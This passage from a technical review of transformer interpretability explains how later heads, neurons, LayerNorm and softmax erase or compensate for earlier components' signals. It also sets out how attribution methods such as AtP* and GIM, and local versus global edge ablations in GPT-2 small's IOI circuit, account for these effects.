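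In the two-dimensional example from earlier sections, head A wrote (0, 2) at the receiving token and the stream there was (1, 2). The ratio is (1 × 0 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 1. Suppose a head E, between A and the later head, writes (0.5, −1.8). E's ratio is −3.6 / 4 = −0.9. The stream becomes (1.5, 0.2), with a ratio of 0.4 / 4 = 0.1, so E has removed 90% of A's output and added 0.5 in the other dimension. The ratio counts everything along A's direction, whichever component wrote it, so it can be near 1 even if A's own output was removed.

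On 300 samples of GELU-4L's training text, head 0.2 gave the most striking results. Its median ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads. Six of those eight heads, 2.2 to 2.7, consistently wrote against head 0.2's output, with a combined median ratio of −0.907. In a quarter of cases the combined ratio was below −1.128, so the six heads wrote more than enough to cancel what head 0.2 had written.

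The six heads could have a negative ratio without responding to head 0.2. They might write a fixed vector that happens to point the other way, or another component might drive both them and head 0.2. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, and left their queries and keys unchanged. The median ratio after layer 2's attention then stayed at 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the removal in that layer depends on this direct path. The ratio still fell after layer 2, so later components probably contribute to the removal too.

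### Logit contributions that misled

Head 0.2's logit contribution often overstates its effect on the prediction, because six later heads erase part of what it writes. Janiak and colleagues compared head 0.2's contribution with that of the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on head 0.2. They measured both contributions to the difference between the logits of the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 text samples. The correlation was −0.70, and the erasing heads removed about 0.61 logits on average for each logit that head 0.2 contributed.

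They then looked for prompts on which the head's contribution would be misleading. They chose four tokens whose logits the head's output tends to raise, and wrote a prompt for each that made it the natural next token:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
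| The start of a method definition in a Python class | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

On each prompt, head 0.2 appeared to help the right answer. The researchers then replaced the head's input with the input it receives on 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and its contribution barely changed. The head still appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" when its input had nothing to do with cupboards. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other heads that seemed important on these prompts.

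The erasers cancel much of head 0.2's contribution, but the head also writes nearly the same thing whatever the text, so its contribution would reveal little about the cupboard sentence even if nothing erased it. In this it resembles the layer-0 components that Chen and colleagues compared to a bias term. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, because a constant contribution helps the right answer on some prompts and the wrong one on others. They also recommend checking contributions against activation patching.

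### Late MLP layers and anti-erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues, who named the Hydra effect, studied a Chinchilla model whose late MLP layers lower the logit of the top-ranked word, and lower it less after an ablation. How much of the compensation this explains depends on which attention layer the researchers ablate. For early layers, most of the predictable compensation came from later attention layers. By layer 22, the MLP response was the more predictable part. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, and little came from other heads contributing more.

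Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible. They resample-ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose the most after the ablation. This neuron usually lowered that logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only its total contribution would have missed the neurons that lowered it.

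Picking the neuron with the largest rise favours neurons that started low, which makes the pattern look somewhat cleaner than it is. Still, they found large repair from small numbers of neurons in all four models they tested this way. In Llama-7B, the top neuron alone made up for 10% of head 30.8's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they examined, even though the layer has 11,008 neurons. A few neurons could frequently account for most of the layer's net repair.

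Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 60% of the other neurons barely changed, while the rest changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of the layer's 4,096 neurons accounted for only about half of the total absolute change. In Llama-7B, the largest of the four models, only the top-ranked neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation, so erasure explains less of the pattern there.

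The neurons responsible also vary from one prompt to another. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons may suppress different groups of related tokens. A researcher who identifies the neurons that erase a head's output on one prompt can't assume that the same ones will do so on the next.

### Why weaker erasure looks like self-repair

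When an ablation removes a signal, the later component that was cancelling it cancels less, as in the earlier erasure case. This reduction counts as self-repair, although no other component has replaced the missing signal.

Whether to trust the total effect depends on how later layers respond to a component. If a backup head takes over after an ablation, the total effect understates what the original head did in the normal run. If later layers erase the component's output, the total effect correctly measures what the component and the erasure together contributed, which is only what remained after the cancellation. But the layers in between still received the full signal. In GELU-4L, head 0.2's output was intact throughout layer 1, so components there could have used it in ways that don't appear in head 0.2's net contribution to the logits.

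A contribution can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. If an early component contributes 1 to a logit and the eraser responds with −1.2, the net is −0.2, and deleting the early component raises the logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) warns that such reversals can occur when researchers score early heads by their direct path to the output. The six erasing heads in GELU-4L overshot in at least a quarter of cases, although Janiak and colleagues measured this along head 0.2's output vector rather than for a particular logit.

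### Erased signals in attention scores

The projection ratio is more informative about attention scores than the logit experiments are, because it tracks the vector a head wrote instead of its effect on one token's logit. If later heads remove 90% of that vector, they remove 90% of its contribution to every score computed afterwards from that token. Anything those later heads write in other directions can also affect the scores.

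In the two-dimensional example, a component's contribution is twice the first number it wrote plus three times the second. Head E's output of (0.5, −1.8) therefore contributes 1 − 5.4 = −4.4, and the score falls from 8 to 3.6:

| Component | Contribution | With A and E grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6 | 1.6 |
| Head E | −4.4 | in the row above |
| Head C | 4 | 4 |
| Embedding | −2 | −2 |
| Score | 3.6 | 3.6 |

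A method that keeps only positive contributions drops E and ranks A above C. When we group A with its eraser, E, C contributes 2.5 times as much as the pair. Other attribution methods can also miss suppression. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces logits instead of probabilities and, according to its discussion section, misses heads such as the negative name-movers in the IOI circuit.

Grouping gives the right net value only if E's whole contribution is a response to A. In that case, deleting A lowers the score by 1.6, assuming that the source token's vector and LayerNorm's divisor stay fixed. If −1 of E's −4.4 is instead a response to head C, deleting A removes only −3.4 of E's contribution, and the score falls by 2.6. If E doesn't respond to A at all, the score falls by the full 6.

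If the eraser is an attention head, a researcher can calculate part of its response without an ablation. With the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor fixed, a head's output is linear in what it reads. The part of E's output that came from A is then

$$\mathbf{r} = \alpha\, P\, \mathbf{o}_A$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight that E gives to the token where A wrote, and $P$ is E's combined value and output matrix, including the normalisation. If E attends only to that token and $P$ multiplies A's output by −0.9, then $\mathbf{r} = -0.9\,\mathbf{o}_A$. This is the kind of head that Elhage and colleagues described. The contribution of $\mathbf{o}_A + \mathbf{r}$ is the net value we want.

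This calculation misses responses that depend on where the erasing head attends. Head 10.7's copy suppression is largely a response of this kind, because the name-movers influence its query. MLP layers are even harder to account for, because their neurons are nonlinear and their response to one input depends on the others. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* similarly says that a learned linear correction could in principle account for later attention heads that amplify or cancel a signal, but not for what MLP layers do to it.

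A layer that removes what an earlier layer wrote can affect a head's attention score only if it comes before that head. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the removal comes too late for most heads. In Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a few tokens acquire massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes these values, and the MLP in the 31st writes values of similar size and opposite sign. The layers in between typically change those dimensions by 100 to 1,000 times less.

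Heads in most of the network therefore receive the massive activations almost intact. The same tokens often become attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention whatever their meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) sets out how one large write could have this effect. Once it dominates a token's normalised vector, it also dominates the token's key. If this gives the token a score at least $\gamma$ above each of its $T-1$ competitors, measured just before the softmax, its attention weight is at least

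$$\frac{1}{1 + (T-1)e^{-\gamma}}$$

With 1,000 tokens and a margin of 10, the weight is at least 0.96. A researcher who grouped this write with the component that erases it in the second-to-last layer would get a net value near zero and miss the write's influence on all the heads in between.

### Evidence from larger models

The most direct evidence of erasure comes from small models like GELU-4L, where researchers identified both the component that writes an output and the later components that erase it, and tested the link between them. Studies of larger models usually do only part of this. For example, Sun and colleagues identify the late erasing layers by the size and sign of their output.

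Ahmad and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed an early signal and measured how later units responded. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron opposed the model's true-or-false verdict by 2.1 points in the normal run, but came to support it by 3.9 points as they weakened and then reversed the early signal. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, later units tended to respond more strongly if their input weights were better aligned with what the early neurons wrote (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests a direct connection between the early neurons and the later units. But the experiment measured effects on the verdict, so it doesn't show how much of the early signal remained in the stream for later heads to read.

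Other studies look for erasure by measuring whether each layer's output points with or against the residual stream it receives. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B wrote against the stream on ten maths problems, while the second half mostly strengthened it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this measure to other models and also interprets negative values, where the output points against the stream, as erasure. The measure can't identify which earlier component's output a layer removes, and it can miss new information that the layer writes at the same time.

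In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. They found neurons in the first half of the network that fire almost only on particular tokens, including 5,351 in the largest model. Over 80% of these neurons write an update to the residual stream that lowers the logit of the token that triggers them. One fires on "school" and its variants, lowers their logits, and raises those of "girl", "boy" and "district". If these neurons remove the token's identity from the residual stream, an embedding's contribution to a later attention score could include a part that they have cancelled.

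Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a related loss of information in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of names and of words split into several tokens, information about the current and previous tokens disappears rapidly in the early layers. Erasure could explain this, but the model could also be transforming the information into a representation of the whole word.

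Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, followed up the weight pattern that Elhage and colleagues had noticed. In 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters, they found that neurons in the early-middle layers tended to write along the directions they read, while those in the last few layers tended to write against them. But weights alone can be misleading. One late neuron in OLMo-7B has weights suited to removing the prediction "again", yet it reinforces "again" when that prediction is only weakly present, for example after "once".

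These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B strengthens the stream, because a layer can strengthen the stream overall while some of its neurons remove particular signals. The pattern also differs between models. Gerstner and Schütze note that in GPT-2 the neurons that write against their input are mostly in earlier layers.

Late MLP layers do not always oppose the answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that patching MLP outputs showed the late MLP layers mostly reinforcing the correct answer, although the researchers had expected them to suppress it. The suppression seemed to come from many small contributions spread across attention and MLP layers, which would be much harder to group with a single writer.

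Cancellation may be more severe for attention scores than for logits, though the evidence is indirect. Across 18 models, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token typically totalled about seven times the net contribution in its favour. In the model with GPT-2 small's architecture, about a dozen upstream components were enough to account for 90% of the net input to an MLP neuron. Ignoring the signs raised the number of components needed roughly a thousandfold, compared with about twentyfold at the output. Oskin measured this for MLP neurons, but attention heads read from the same residual stream, so their queries and keys may involve similar cancellation. Contributions can also cancel without one being a response to the other, so these totals can't show how much of the cancellation is erasure.

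## How LayerNorm and softmax change after an ablation

LayerNorm and softmax can compensate for an ablation even when every later component writes exactly what it did before, unlike backup heads and erasing neurons, which compensate by writing something different. LayerNorm divides the whole residual stream by one number, and softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so removing one part changes how much the other parts count.

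### Deriving the LayerNorm effect

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia-160M, where each layer's heads and MLP run in parallel. Only the final LayerNorm takes this head's output as input, so deleting the head changes only the final residual stream. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in the correct token's logit.

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the final stream, $S$ the number LayerNorm divides it by, and $\mathbf{w}$ the direction that raises the logit, with LayerNorm's other steps folded in. The logit is then $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}/S$. The ablation changes the stream by $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ and the divisor to $S'$, so the new logit is

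$$\text{logit}' = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{x} + \Delta\mathbf{h})}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}}{S} + \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\Delta\mathbf{h}}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

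Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor therefore produces 0.29 logits of self-repair. If the ratio were about 1.034, the ablation would have no effect on the logit, and at any higher ratio the logit would rise.

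LayerNorm compensates less when the measure is a logit difference, because it rescales both logits. Rescaling by 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit difference of 10, but only 0.07 to the average IOI difference of 3.56. If the model already prefers the wrong name, this rescaling strengthens that preference.

### Why the divisor usually shrinks

The divisor is proportional to the length of the stream vector once LayerNorm has subtracted the mean. Deleting a head's output shortens the vector unless that output pointed against the rest of the stream. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1. The table gives $S/S'$ for a zero ablation and for a replacement vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest:

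| Head's original output | Zero ablation | Replacement vector |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the rest | 1.005 | 1.000 |
| Partly aligned with the rest (cosine 0.3) | 1.034 | 1.029 |

Rushing and Nanda suggest that alignment is common on tokens where a head has a large direct effect. If the head strongly predicts the correct token, other components probably predict it too and write in a similar direction. A replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point in that direction.

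They tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, using the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The percentages measure how often the divisor shrank, but not by how much.

Zero-ablating another head in the same layer shortened the residual stream by around 5%. With the logit and direct effect from the worked example, a 5% shorter stream would raise the logit by about 0.26. In the experiments, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping. The choice of ablation doesn't always matter this much. For one head in GPT-2 small's last layer, all three kinds changed LayerNorm's divisor by similar amounts.

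#### The 30% estimate

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair. For each token, they subtracted the changes in later heads and MLP layers from a head's self-repair and attributed the remainder to LayerNorm. They divided this remainder by the head's direct effect on that token, cut off values below 0% or above 100%, and averaged over the same top 2% of tokens. The average was around 30% across many layers of several models.

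This figure is a share of the direct effect, not the repair. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and later computation restores 0.3, of which LayerNorm supplies 0.15, then LayerNorm restores 30% of the direct effect but provides half of the repair. The cut-off also makes the average hard to interpret, because LayerNorm could restore 30% on every token, or everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as evidence that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

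The same effect occurs in models that use RMSNorm, the LayerNorm variant used in Llama, which divides by the vector's size without subtracting the mean. A researcher can avoid the effect by holding the divisor fixed during the ablation. A more drastic option is to remove LayerNorm from the model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can replace LayerNorm with a linear transformation in every GPT-2 model without a substantial loss of performance. An ablation then can't change the divisor, but the fine-tuned model differs systematically from the original, so its circuits may not be the same.

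### Rescaled attention scores

The earlier formula for an attention score has the same form, with the score in place of the logit and a ratio $r$ that combines the changes in the receiving and source tokens' divisors. In the first section's example, head 8.6 has a score of 28.1. If an upstream head contributes 1 point to that score, no other component responds, and $r$ is 1.02, then deleting the upstream head lowers the score by 0.46. If the score were −28.1, the same deletion would lower it by 1.58. The results differ because multiplying by an $r$ above 1 moves a score further from zero, which compensates for a lost positive contribution only when the score is positive.

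A smaller divisor at a source token changes only that token's score, but at the receiving token it multiplies every score in the row by the same ratio, which makes the head's attention slightly more concentrated. With scores of 24 and 8, a ratio of 1.05 raises the weight on the first token from 0.88 to 0.89. Rushing and Nanda measured the final LayerNorm, so their results don't give typical ratios at the inputs to attention heads.

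### Backup heads with LayerNorm frozen

Rescaling can increase a later head's contribution without changing what the head writes, so it could make ordinary heads look like backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests this possibility for the name-movers' backups in GPT-2 small by recording every LayerNorm's divisor in the normal run and reusing those values in the ablated runs.

The search separated documented backups from other heads better with the divisors frozen, raising its AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. Freezing the subtracted mean as well gave 0.978. After the name-movers were removed, the backups' effects still grew about 81% as much as they had without freezing, while the average growth in the other heads' effects fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had therefore inflated the other heads' effects, which made the backups harder to pick out. It may also have supplied up to a fifth of the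 backup signal, but it did not create that signal.

### When a contribution leaves attention unchanged

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a name-mover gives "Mary" a score of 40 and "John" a score of 24, and an upstream head contributes 16 points to both. Deleting the upstream head lowers the scores to 24 and 8. After the division by 8, the scores are 5 and 3 before the deletion and 3 and 1 after it, so the weight on "Mary" is 0.88 in both cases. The contribution of 16 and the measured total effect of −16 on each score are both correct, but the name-mover's attention does not change.

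GPT-2 adds the same learned constant to every key. The constant's product with the query is the same for every source token, so it shifts all the scores in a row equally and leaves the attention weights unchanged. An upstream head that writes to the receiving token can have a partly shared effect. If it contributes 6 points to the score for "Mary" and 5 to the score for "John", only the 1-point difference affects how the later head divides its attention between them. Subtracting the average score of the competing tokens, as Franco and Crovella did in their later work, removes the shared part.

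### When two tokens carry the same information

A change to a single score does move attention, but the head's output may still stay the same. *WISH* (2026), which ranks attention heads in vision-language models, derives where the attention goes when a researcher blocks a head from some of its tokens. If the blocked tokens had a total weight of $\alpha_R$, each remaining weight becomes

$$\alpha_k' = \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_R}$$

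With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, blocking the first token doubles the other two to 0.8 and 0.2. The remaining tokens also keep their proportions when a score falls by a limited amount. If one token's weight changes from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$, the head's averaged value vector therefore changes by

$$(\alpha' - \alpha)\,(\mathbf{v} - \bar{\mathbf{v}})$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is that token's value vector and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is the weighted average of the others. The change is zero if the two are equal, however much attention has moved.

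Edin, Christensen and colleagues call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). The following numbers are close to their example. Two tokens have a value of 1, a third has a value of 0, and the researcher blocks the tokens separately and then together:

| Blocked | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.96 |
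| First token | 0, 0.92, 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Second token | 0.92, 0, 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Blocking either token alone lowers the output by only 0.04, so each seems to matter very little. Blocking both lowers it by 0.96, which is 13 times the sum of the separate effects, using unrounded values.

Whether this hides an upstream head's effect depends on where the head wrote. If it wrote to the first source token, deleting the head lowers only that token's score, and attention shifts to the second token. If it wrote to the receiving token and helped the query match both source tokens, deleting the head lowers both scores, and the output can change a lot. The head might contribute the same 6 points to the first token's score in both cases.

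Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in real models among the most important 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and increasing any of those weights would affect the output by nearly the same amount. Every input contained some, averaging 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the chosen cut-offs and don't show what share of important attention is redundant. For the cases found in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

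### Correcting gradient-based estimates

Ablating components one at a time soon becomes impractical. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates every effect on a pair of prompts from two normal runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, meaning how quickly the output would change if each activation changed slightly. The estimate is

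$$\hat{I} = (\mathbf{a}_{\text{other}} - \mathbf{a}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{a}}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation in the original run, $\mathbf{a}_{\text{other}}$ is its value on the other prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's performance. Unlike a contribution to a score, this estimate follows an effect through the softmax and all later layers, but it treats them as if they were linear.

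#### AtP\*

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and corrected both in a method called AtP\*.

The first is saturation, which happens when a token has nearly all of a head's attention. A small change in the token's score then hardly moves its weight, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose a token's weight is 0.998 and patching lowers its score by 10 after the division by 8. The weight falls by about 0.98, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02. AtP\* recalculates the softmax with the patched query or key, and uses gradients only for what comes after the attention weights. Changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportion to each other, so AtP\* can do this for every query and key with less compute than two extra runs.

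The second is cancellation between an effect's direct and indirect parts. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 3.0 and an indirect effect of −2.7, for a total of 0.3. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.03, which is ten times too small. AtP\* uses a correction called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer and blocks the gradient through a different layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates:

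$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_{\ell}\right|$$

Suppose the model in this example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 3.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.03. These estimates sum to 3.3, and dividing by 11 gives 0.3. This matches the true total exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible.

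Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, GradDrop recovered three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had badly underestimated on a prompt about cities and countries. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, while the median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the underestimate, it must have been between indirect paths.

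For attention heads, most of the improvement came from recalculating the softmax. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because different effects cancel on different prompts.

GradDrop corrects for cancellation in the normal run, so it isn't designed to find a backup that becomes important only after an ablation. Among the attribution methods that *Conditional Co-Ablation* applied to the unmodified model, GradDrop ranked the documented backups best, but its AUC was only 0.665. The AUC rose to 0.938 when the researchers instead ranked heads by how much removing the name-movers changed their GradDrop score. With the name-movers removed, gradients worked nearly as well as real ablations of the candidate heads.

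#### Gradient Interaction Modifications

AtP\* still estimates the effect of changing one component at a time. When two tokens carry the same information, the true effect is small, so estimating it more accurately would not help. Edin and colleagues instead try to estimate what would happen if several interacting scores changed together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways.

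For softmax, the gradient with respect to token $j$'s score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output logit and $g_k$ is how strongly the logit depends on token $k$'s weight. Tokens carrying the same information have equal values of $g$, so their terms vanish. Only differences from other tokens remain, and those tokens usually have tiny weights. GIM flattens the weights during the backward pass by halving the scores before the softmax. In the three-token example, the third token's weight rises from 0.04 to 0.13, and the product $\alpha_j\alpha_k$ that multiplies the remaining difference rises from 0.019 to 0.055.

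GIM also holds LayerNorm's divisor fixed, which removes the rescaling effect. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, such as queries and keys. Otherwise the estimate would count their joint effect twice, as happened in the earlier example when we summed one head's contributions through two tokens. Edin and colleagues admit that halving is crude, because a component may affect the query much more than the key. If a head affects only the query, halving would turn a correct contribution of 6 into 3.

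They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits of increasing size from each method's highest-ranked connections. The score below is the area under a curve showing how much of the model's logit difference those circuits recover. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components that reduce the logit difference can produce a larger difference than the whole model.

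| Method | Average over all tasks | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 |
| Patching each connection separately | – | 2.30 | 1.21 |

On Qwen-2.5, GIM clearly beat the much slower method of actually patching every connection. This would be expected if single interventions underrate redundant components, but the benchmark doesn't isolate that cause. On a second score, which penalises circuits for doing better than the model as well as worse, GIM did only about as well as the averaged-gradient method. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's main advantage is telling helpful components from harmful ones.

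The softmax correction motivated the method but seems to contribute the least. Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn on the related task of ranking input tokens by their influence on an answer. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax correction, to 0.37 without the fixed divisor, and to 0.09 without the halving. The order varied between models and datasets, but removing the softmax correction usually had the smallest effect.

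Holding the divisor fixed doesn't always improve the estimate. In a toy model that contains only a normalisation step, Kramár and colleagues show that it generally makes the estimate worse when the patched vector is close to the original, as it is when a researcher patches one head in a large stream. Such a patch changes LayerNorm's divisor, and an estimate with a fixed divisor leaves out that change. The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit at once, which is a much larger change and may be why the fixed divisor helped GIM.

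## Testing contributions by local and global interventions

A contribution predicts how far a later head's attention score would fall if one upstream signal were removed from that head's input. Researchers test this prediction by editing the signal and running the model again. A local intervention edits the signal only at the later head's input, while a global intervention edits it where the upstream head writes it, so the change can affect all later layers. When the two interventions give different results, something besides the direct connection between the two heads must be affecting the score.

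### Editing one connection at a time

Franco and Crovella ran both tests on the connections, or edges, in their trace of GPT-2 small, using 256 IOI prompts. Each edge links an upstream head to a later head through one token. They projected the upstream head's output at that token onto the slices that carry the later head's signal. The result, $\mathbf{h}$, is the part of the output that their tracing formula counts. They then made one of four edits:

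| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Subtract $\mathbf{h}$ from the upstream head's output | Subtract $\mathbf{h}$ from the later head's input |
| Boosting | Add $\mathbf{h}$ to the upstream head's output | Add $\mathbf{h}$ to the later head's input |

After each edit, they recomputed the rest of the model and recorded the change in the logit difference. As a control, they repeated the edits with an equal number of slices drawn at random from those outside the signal. This tests whether the chosen directions matter more than other directions the later head can read. The control matches the number of directions, but not necessarily the length of the vector removed.

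The signal usually occupied fewer than 20 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and a local edit typically changed the length of the token's vector by less than 1%. Such small edits kept the model close to states that real inputs produce, unlike many ablations. They could still trigger compensation, however, because the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond even to partial reductions in the name-movers' output.

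Almost every tested edge lowered performance when ablated, and boosting generally raised it. Edges with larger contributions tended to have larger effects. The boosts are more convincing evidence than the ablations because many kinds of damage make a model worse, but there is no reason to expect that reversing the sign of an arbitrary edit would make it better.

Franco and Crovella also recorded attention scores for some of the edges, and these fell after every kind of ablation they show. For local ablations, that result was close to certain in advance. Subtracting $\mathbf{h}$ from the receiving token's vector lowers the score by

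$$\mathbf{h}^\top\,\Omega\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

which is the upstream head's exact share of the score through the signal slices. The local fall in the score therefore checks the arithmetic, and only the change in the logit difference gives new information about the model. For edges through a source token, even that change has two possible causes. The edit, as Franco and Crovella define it, applies to the later head's whole input at that token, so it can alter what the head copies as well as how much it attends.

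### When local and global effects differ

Suppose an upstream head writes a signal worth 3 points of a later head's score. The fall in the score then depends on what happens between the two heads:

| Between the two heads | Fall after local ablation | Fall after global ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing responds to the signal | 3 | 3 |
| A later component erases 80% of it | 3 | 0.6 |
| A backup supplies 2 points when it is missing | 3 | 1 |
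| A relay adds 1.5 points when it is present | 3 | 4.5 |

In the second row, only 0.6 of the signal's original 3 points reach the later head's input, but the local test subtracts all 3. This leaves the later head with a signal of −2.4, which the model would not have produced by itself. A large local effect therefore doesn't show that the later head was receiving the full signal.

Franco and Crovella found some edges where the local intervention changed performance more than the global one. They write that this is "presumably" because other components modify the signal downstream. Erasure and backup would both fit that description, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them because Franco and Crovella didn't follow the signal through the layers in between. The difference could also arise without any modification, if the same signal also feeds a head that works against the correct answer,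 such as negative name-mover 10.7. A global ablation would then weaken that head too, and the two effects on the logit difference would partly cancel.

For other edges, the global intervention had the larger effect. Franco and Crovella again say this is "presumably" because several paths share the signal. If three heads read one signal and losing it at each head lowers the logit difference by 0.1, a local ablation lowers it by 0.1 and a global one by 0.3. There is some reason to expect sharing, because when they measured the signal that name-mover 9.9 responds to at source tokens, its strength cleanly separated names from other words. Any head that attends to names could use it. But a relay, as in the last row of the table, would also make the global effect larger.

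#### Parallel and serial paths

In a larger edit, Franco and Crovella ablated all the traced edges from layer-0 heads 0.9 and 0.11. Global ablation had a significant effect on performance, and a larger one when they ablated both heads' edges together. Local ablation, applied at the later heads' inputs, had a smaller effect. They take this to suggest that the model has redundant paths for the task, such as the backup name-movers.

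The difference could arise without redundancy. The trace leaves out MLP layers, so the local edits did not change those layers' inputs. The global edits reached every MLP layer, starting at layer 0. They could therefore have had a larger effect because they removed information from more of the model.

They also compared edges on parallel paths with successive edges on a single path. Suppose ablating one edge lowers the logit difference by 0.2 and ablating another lowers it by 0.3. If the edges lie on separate paths that each carry part of the information, ablating both should lower it by about 0.5. If they lie on the same path, the two ablations block mostly the same information, so the total should be closer to 0.3. Effects were often additive for parallel edges and often not for serial ones, so the arrangement of edges in the trace reflects how the model passes information.

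Additive effects show that several paths contribute, but not that one path compensates when another is ablated. If one did, ablating both would have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

#### The exception at head 9.6

Edges into name-mover 9.6 at the last token behaved differently. Local ablations lowered the head's attention score but improved performance, while global ablations lowered both. Boosting the signal by adding it at 9.6's input made the model worse. Franco and Crovella found this pattern for every local edge into the head that they tested, so a single unusual edge can't explain it.

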